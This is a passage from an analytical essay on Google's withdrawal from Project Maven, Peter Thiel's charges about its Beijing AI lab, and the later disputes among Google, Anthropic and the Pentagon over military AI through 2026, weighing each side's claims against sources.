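An opinion article in Newsday dismissed Mnuchin's finding, arguing that nobody could have examined the matter seriously in the eight days since Trump's promise. The writer also thought that Mnuchin, who was about to travel to Beijing, had done the Chinese government a favour. The haste is a good reason for doubt, though officials may have started looking before July. Mnuchin's statement is also weak because it addressed whether Google was working with the Chinese government, while Dunford was worried about help that Google never intended to give. Mnuchin's remark about open-source technology is more relevant to that worry, because the PLA can download open-source software whether or not Google has an office in China.

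### Thiel's argument in the New York Times

On 1 August the New York Times published an article by Thiel (2019), in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, that left out the spies and the treason. He now thought "naïve" the most charitable word for Google's decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI is a military technology.
2. China requires everyone who does research there to share it with the PLA.
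3. Google opened an AI laboratory in Beijing while ending its AI contract with the Pentagon.
4. Google was therefore sharing a military technology with a rival while withholding it from its own country.

Thiel supported his claim about AI well by pointing to computer vision and data analysis rather than science fiction. These mundane tasks help any army gather intelligence, and Maven used AI in this way. He went too far in predicting that generals would be the first users of machine learning, since photo apps were already sorting pictures automatically, as Li had mentioned in her post about the Beijing centre. Thiel accepted that AI is dual-use, and if it is, whether a piece of research helps an army depends on what the research is.

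Thiel's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about sharing. "No intensive investigation is required to confirm this," he wrote, less than three weeks after asking the FBI and the CIA to investigate. He said readers needed only to glance at the Communist Party's constitution, to which Xi Jinping had added the principle of "civil-military fusion" in 2017. According to Thiel, this principle "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the PLA.

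The Communist Party's constitution, as amended on 24 October 2017, does not impose a duty to share research (Communist Party of China, 2017). It places a "military-civilian integration strategy" last in a list of seven strategies that the Party must carry out, after rural vitalisation and sustainable development. The list is part of a passage about economic growth and does not mention laboratories or foreign companies. A later paragraph commits the Party to strengthening the PLA "through reform and technology", without specifying whose technology.

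The Party had written the policy into its constitution, as Thiel said, but he was wrong about what the text requires. The Party does want civilian research to serve the armed forces, and it has ways to press a company even without a law. This supports the weaker conclusion that Google took a risk by opening the laboratory. Thiel quoted Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defence secretary, as saying "you don't know whether you're working on a project for the military or not", which fits this weaker argument better than the one Thiel made.

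He was right about Google's two decisions but made them look like a single choice. The executives had wanted both projects and gave up Maven only under pressure from their employees.

Thiel also had money and position at stake. He co-founded and chaired Palantir, a data-analysis company that sold to the Pentagon and later became a leading contractor on Maven. He also sat on the board of Facebook, which competed with Google for online advertising, though he had sold most of his shares in 2017. Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* recorded that the Times first described him only as "an entrepreneur and investor" and added both companies later. Gizmodo disclosed that it had its own grievance, because Thiel had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company. Thiel's interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they do not make his argument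 wrong. His misreading of the constitution would be just as serious if he had no stake.

### What became of the Beijing laboratory

Both of the centre's leaders had left by the time Dunford testified. Fei-Fei Li returned to Stanford University in the autumn of 2018. Jia Li left for Stanford's medical school about two months later, according to a TechNode (2018) report published the day before Dunford spoke at Halifax. Google disbanded the centre around the end of 2019, a few months after Thiel's article.

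Little is publicly known about what the centre produced. Fei-Fei Li had promised published research and support for conferences, but Google's later note on her post mentions no paper, method or product. TechNode credits Jia Li with work on cloud research and machine-learning tools for developers, but does not say how much of it came from Beijing. Without knowing what the centre's results were, critics cannot support the transfer charge by tracing one to the PLA, and Google's defenders cannot point to a list of harmless papers.

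Amazon's AI laboratory in Shanghai, which opened in 2018, is one example of what such a place can produce. Its researchers played a key part in creating the Deep Graph Library, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS reportedly shutters AI research lab in Shanghai* (2025). The library is a free tool, available for download anywhere in the world, for training neural networks on graphs, which are records of how things are connected. An intelligence agency might use it to map a network of suspects, or a bank to look for fraud.

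Amazon opened that laboratory in the same year that Jeff Bezos defended working for the Pentagon. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centres in China. If a laboratory in China helps the PLA, it does so whether or not its owner works for the Pentagon, so the transfer charge should have applied to all of these companies. Critics singled out Google because it had withdrawn from Maven, which is relevant to the double-standard charge but did not affect what the PLA received.

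Google's smart-speaker project with Huawei involved closer cooperation than publishing papers. Google suspended the project after the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Rubio (2019). The senators asked whether Google would resume the work if the government lifted the ban, but did not indicate that the PLA had learned anything from the speaker.

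### The route from civilian research to the PLA

Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that there did not seem to be "definitive evidence", at least in publicly available sources, that Google's activities in China had directly benefited Chinese military technology. Dunford and Shanahan had access to secret intelligence, so the lack of public evidence does not rule out such a benefit. But Mnuchin, who served in the same government, reported nothing of concern.

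Kania saw "a real risk" that Google's presence in China could help the PLA, both by transferring technology and by training talented people, though she said the risk was not unique to Google. She named Fudan University and Tsinghua University among the company's "current and potential partners" there, and said both were involved in and committed to military-civil fusion.

Better evidence about the Chinese side of this route came six years later, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA, and less often state-owned defence companies, awarded in 2023 and 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state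 ownership. Together, those companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

The older defence industry still got most of the money. State-owned enterprises won contracts worth $747,340 on average, more than four times the average for the other companies. Those other companies received about a quarter of the disclosed value. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research body with long-standing defence ties, won 92 together with its affiliates.

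Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua, which had cooperation agreements with two state aerospace groups, won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military links had rated "low risk", won five. McFaul and colleagues stress that these universities went beyond any basic research and were building things with clear military applications. Kania's concern about Tsinghua was therefore well founded, and an American company could not rely on a Chinese university's civilian status to keep its work away from the PLA.

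None of this shows that Google's laboratory contributed anything. A notice typically records what the PLA bought, who bid, who won and often the price, but not where the winner's engineers trained or whose methods they used. The earliest notices also date from about three years after Google closed the centre. The collection leaves out secret contracts and covers a small fraction of the PLA's published purchasing, and McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the pattern they found. The notices are some evidence against Thiel's account of compulsory sharing, since an army that automatically received all of the country's research would have less need to hold competitions for AI work. But that evidence is limited, because the PLA was mostly paying for working systems rather than research.

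A 2021 CSET study found that military-civil fusion was helping the PLA acquire commercial products from outside China as well as from private Chinese companies. But someone can buy a finished product and pass it on, whereas a basic research laboratory mainly produces papers and trained people.

### The arms-race objection and the critics' best answer

Kania and Helen Toner, another analyst of Chinese AI, had both objected in 2018 to describing AI as an arms race. Rivals in an arms race build weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and American and Chinese researchers build on each other's published work. Toner, writing with Remco Zwetsloot and Jeffrey Ding, warned against zero-sum thinking, in which any Chinese progress counts as an American defeat. In 2019 Kania called the openness of American research, including some partnerships with Chinese institutions, a large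 competitive advantage. In *Trump's Techno-Nationalism*, Moore (2019) saw a related danger in Trump's response to Thiel, a "techno-nationalism" that raised ethical, legal and political questions for American companies.

The objection seriously weakens Thiel's comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worked on a bomb in secret, because Google's researchers in Beijing meant to publish their work. It also weakens the assumption that every laboratory in China helps the PLA.

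Critics can accept all of this and still have a good answer. Basic AI research is dual-use, and even when it is published openly, much of what researchers know never appears in a paper, such as which approaches failed, how to get a large system to train and how to run a team. They take that knowledge to their next job. A month after Google announced the laboratory, MacroPolo noted that China's science ministry had already chosen Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a "national team" for AI. A firm that had been an iFlytek subsidiary until 2021 later won 20 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied, more than any other company without reported state ownership. A researcher who trained at Google in Beijing could have moved to a company like that without the involvement of a Party cell, theft or a legal order.

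This argument is stronger than anything Dunford or Thiel offered in 2019, because it assumes only that researchers change jobs in the ordinary way. But it describes a possibility, and the critics did not name anyone who had made such a move. A researcher could also have learned the same skills at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing or at Stanford, where both of the Google centre's leaders went. The US government therefore has a reason to consider rules for every company and university that trains AI researchers who may later work in China, but much less reason to accuse Google in particular of helping the PLA.

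## 2020 to 2026: how the episode was used, and Google's return to military work

### Who replaced Google

Cukor had wanted Google to provide software to detect objects and a digital map that would show each detection with its coordinates, which *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes as "a kind of Google Earth for war". Palantir took on the map, though AI News (2019) reported more broadly that it had taken up the Maven contract after Google left. Cukor flew to the company to pitch the idea, and it built a pilot over about six months in competition with other firms, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, now the programme's main platform. For better detection software, Maven's staff turned to suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

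Kraus dates Palantir's work on the platform to 2018, so the company already had a stake in Maven when Thiel, its chairman, attacked Google for leaving. Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, but one member of the Maven team said the project "brought Palantir back to life".

Maven had four AI start-ups under contract two months before Google joined, according to ITIF's *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (2021). Lieutenant General Shanahan, who directed the programme (and is not the Patrick Shanahan who testified in 2019), told ITIF, a Washington think tank, that Google's engineers on the project were "absolutely world class" and had not been among the protesters. But they came from Google Cloud. Cukor had first approached DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's leading AI research groups, without success.

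### What the exit cost

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes Google's withdrawal as having set back the Pentagon's work on military AI, and Kraus calls it a major setback. Neither gives the length of the delay. For the map, it was probably a matter of months, since Palantir built a pilot in about six. The detection software may have been set back for longer, since Maven kept Google's models only until early 2020 and did not have the engineers who had built them.

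Maven also had problems that predated Google's exit. Shanahan recalled that its staff drove pickup trucks from site to site to collect tapes of drone video. The first algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. The algorithms also had to run on old military systems that were not connected to a cloud. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky for years". Google's engineers might have solved some of these problems sooner, but they could not have done much about the military's old computers and security checks.

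In 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in it. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Work had predicted this kind of harm.

For the claim to be true, Maven without the delay would have to have been running on that drone's video and detected something the crew had missed, and the crew would have to have held fire as a result. Software that labels people and vehicles might have helped if the crew had failed to see someone, but it would have helped much less if they had seen the people and mistaken them for enemies, the error the academics warned about in their 2018 letter. Kraus gives no evidence on any of these points, so the claim is possible but unproven.

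Whatever the delay, military use of Maven grew from 2020 on. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting that year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. By 2026 every branch of the US military was using the system. It combined more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than 50 companies, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). NATO began using its own version in spring 2025.

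The Pentagon keeps Maven's budget secret, but an official gave Manson another measure of its growth, the number of targets the United States could hit in a day. The official said computer vision had raised that number from under 100 to 1,000, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had raised it to 5,000. In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. Manson cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for those totals, and points out that the United States had still not achieved its stated aims. The figures show that the Pentagon got the capability it wanted without Google, but not whether it would have had it sooner, or had a more accurate version, if Google had stayed.

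### The predictions of 2018

The wider withdrawal that Work feared after Google's exit did not happen. Amazon and Microsoft began or continued working with the Defense Department, and Shanahan said start-ups were "not reluctant" to do so. Apple, the main exception among the large companies, declined such work. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). The department did, however, respond to the problem Work had described. Defense One's *What Google’s return to defense AI means* credits the episode with prompting the Pentagon to draft its own AI ethics principles in 2019, partly to reassure technology companies.

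Dunford's forecast is harder to judge. He expected that, unless the country changed course, whoever chaired the Joint Chiefs between late 2023 and late 2025 would be less confident than he was. Some evidence fits this forecast. A British defence official told Manson that American counterparts had whispered in private briefings that they were not ready for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But these officials were not the chairman, and one of the largest American weaknesses Manson describes is shipbuilding, where China has far more capacity for reasons unrelated to Google's departure from Maven.

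It is also unclear how far ahead or behind the United States was in military AI. In 2021 Shanahan judged the two countries "pretty close" in AI generally, but called the PLA's use of it "a little bit of a black hole" for American intelligence. He warned against repeating the "missile gap", the Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did.

Opponents of Google's work on Maven had made predictions too, and some of theirs have held up better. Manson found that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, whatever officials said in public. The academics had expected human review to weaken. When Manson studied the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, its developers described six points at which a person took part in decisions that could lead to a strike. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at another, people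 were moving into a supervisory role. People still made the final decision to fire, but one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### What people took the episode to prove

Cukor had been thinking about China before anyone at Google protested. He wanted defence spending to tie the young commercial AI industry to the United States, so that companies would not look for customers in China. On this view, the Pentagon gets companies to keep working with it by being a good customer, and Google's exit was partly the Pentagon's failure.

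Shanahan drew a similar lesson in November 2019. According to FedScoop, he said that Google had left because of a lack of transparency about Maven, which had made the Pentagon lose control of the story. The entrepreneur Steve Blank taught the episode in much the same way a year later. His *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* (2020) calls Maven an unintentional dry run for how the Pentagon and commercial companies could work together "(or not)", with lessons for both sides.

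In their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, and his deputy, Nicholas Zamiska, argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military research and has an "obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". They blame engineers who "decline to work for the U.S. military but do not hesitate" to build the next app. They name Google, Amazon and Facebook as companies that turned from the state to the consumer, and warn that America and its allies will lose their dominance unless software companies and governments work together again.

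This charge is broader than the one Thiel, Karp's co-founder at Palantir, made in 2019, because it does not depend on anything Google did in China. It is also partly right about the history, since the government did pay for much of the early industry. But Amazon is a poor example, because it had pursued the Pentagon's largest cloud contract and was supplying Maven. Karp and Zamiska also doubted that the companies building large language models would let the military use them, but four of those companies took Pentagon contracts within months of the book's publication. The book describes the mood of 2018 better than the mood of 2025. It also argues for the kind of work that Palantir sells.

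### Google drops its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the 2018 promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI and continued, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights.

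A person familiar with the decision gave Defense One a more commercial explanation. The person said technology and business conditions had changed completely since 2018, called the exit from Maven an "overcorrection", and thought Google should now put the episode behind it for good. Allen, who had praised Maven in 2017, said Google should have made the change years earlier.

Google's stated reason supports helping democratic governments with defence. It does much less to explain why Google dropped the surveillance promise, because a democracy can compete with China without violating international norms on surveillance. The old weapons clause had probably not ruled out Maven. Deleting it allowed Google to take on work that went further than the work its employees had stopped.

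The change was larger for DeepMind. According to Hassabis, the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. He has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google still weighs benefits against harms and still respects international law. That describes how Google makes decisions, but Google has dropped its 2018 promises not to do certain things regardless of the benefits.

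### Anthropic as the new Google

The comparison with Maven returned a year later, when the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in late 2024 to work on classified military networks, the first major AI laboratory to do so. Claude became part of the Maven Smart System. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then pressed four laboratories to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

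In February, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that the dispute was "a similar moment" to 2018, when, he said, Google had not wanted the Pentagon as a cloud customer, Breaking Defense reported. His account was inaccurate. Google had declined to renew its work on drone video but was still willing to sell the military some cloud services. The cases also differ in Anthropic's favour, because Google's employees wanted no part in "the business of war", while Anthropic wanted to keep working for the military under two limits. Anthropic had even entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, Manson told Hendrix, though the Pentagon did not select it.

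Michael mainly argued that it was "not democratic" for a company to impose rules beyond those that Congress had passed. AEI, a Washington think tank, considers it reasonable to start from the view that the state should decide which military uses are lawful. But a law that permits the government to do something does not oblige a particular company to help. Shanahan, who had lost Google as a supplier, sympathised with Anthropic this time. He wrote that no large language model was fit for use in a fully autonomous weapon, and that relying on such models too heavily was "a recipe for catastrophe".

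Other accounts focused more on the employee protest than on the contract. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) suggested that companies might fear another revolt by their engineers, and Fortune (2026) cited Maven in covering the Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court.

At the end of February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic went to court. The order is hard to reconcile with the lost-capability charge. Critics had said in 2018 that losing one supplier would cost lives, yet in 2026 the Pentagon itself chose to cut off a supplier whose model had, according to GZERO Media (2026), helped Maven process five times as many targets a day. Officials must have thought either that they could replace Claude or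 that control over its use mattered more. AEI later reported that the White House was looking for ways to bring Anthropic back, which suggests that replacing it was not easy.

### The agreement of May 2026

Google took the opposite course from Anthropic. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and seven other companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of BBC reporting, lists the other seven as OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection.

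News outlets had obtained Google's terms a few days earlier. The government may use Google's models for any lawful purpose, and Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions. Google must also help adjust the models' safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract states that the government "should not" use the system for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control".

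*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that this sentence places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Even if it were enforceable, it would permit a good deal. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as closer to supervision than to a person making each decision. The contract's wording is nearly the same, so it would add little to that policy.

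Almost 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, compared with nearly 4,000 for the Maven letter. Some staff did not know that the contract existed, so the smaller number does not prove that opinion had shifted. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, also said that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Management held firm and told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

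Google has still refused some weapons work. In February 2026 it dropped out of the drone-swarm contest that Anthropic had entered. Bloomberg News reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources.

### Turner's reply and the October resignations

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, describes the most developed attempt to change the terms. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their verdict. Turner left on 9 June 2026.

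Turner's longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, addresses the argument about China. He accepts for the sake of argument that authoritarian states will win if the United States falls behind in military AI, but says Google could still help democracies compete "without giving in to every demand Trump makes". In his view, it could supply AI for uses it considers ethical, refuse the others, and lobby Congress for legal safeguards.

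The logic is sound, since a duty to help does not imply a duty to help on any terms. In practice, the Pentagon might have rejected Google's terms, as Turner acknowledges, and its treatment of Anthropic shows how a company could suffer for refusing the Pentagon's. But Google probably had some room to bargain, because OpenAI appears to have won firmer wording on surveillance, although it has published only part of its contract. The Pentagon had also just cut off one leading laboratory, which should have made it reluctant to lose another.

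The other difficulty is that Turner would exclude autonomous weapons, the use American planners most want for a war with China. They expect Chinese forces to jam the radio links to American drones around Taiwan, and a drone that has lost its link must either choose its own target or fail. For now, a company's refusal to support such weapons matters mostly as a precedent because, as a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone.

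More people left in October. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned because he thought Google's oversight of military and classified uses was neither sufficient nor meaningful. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had stopped working in April, the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to helping the American and Israeli armed forces at all. Better contract terms might have kept Kirsch, but probably not Liguori, whose position is close to that of the employees who wrote to Pichai in 2018.

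Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, and that employees have safe ways to raise concerns. This addresses how Google decides which contracts to sign, but Kirsch was also worried about how the Pentagon then uses Google's models on classified networks, where Google has no veto and, he believes, little knowledge of that use.
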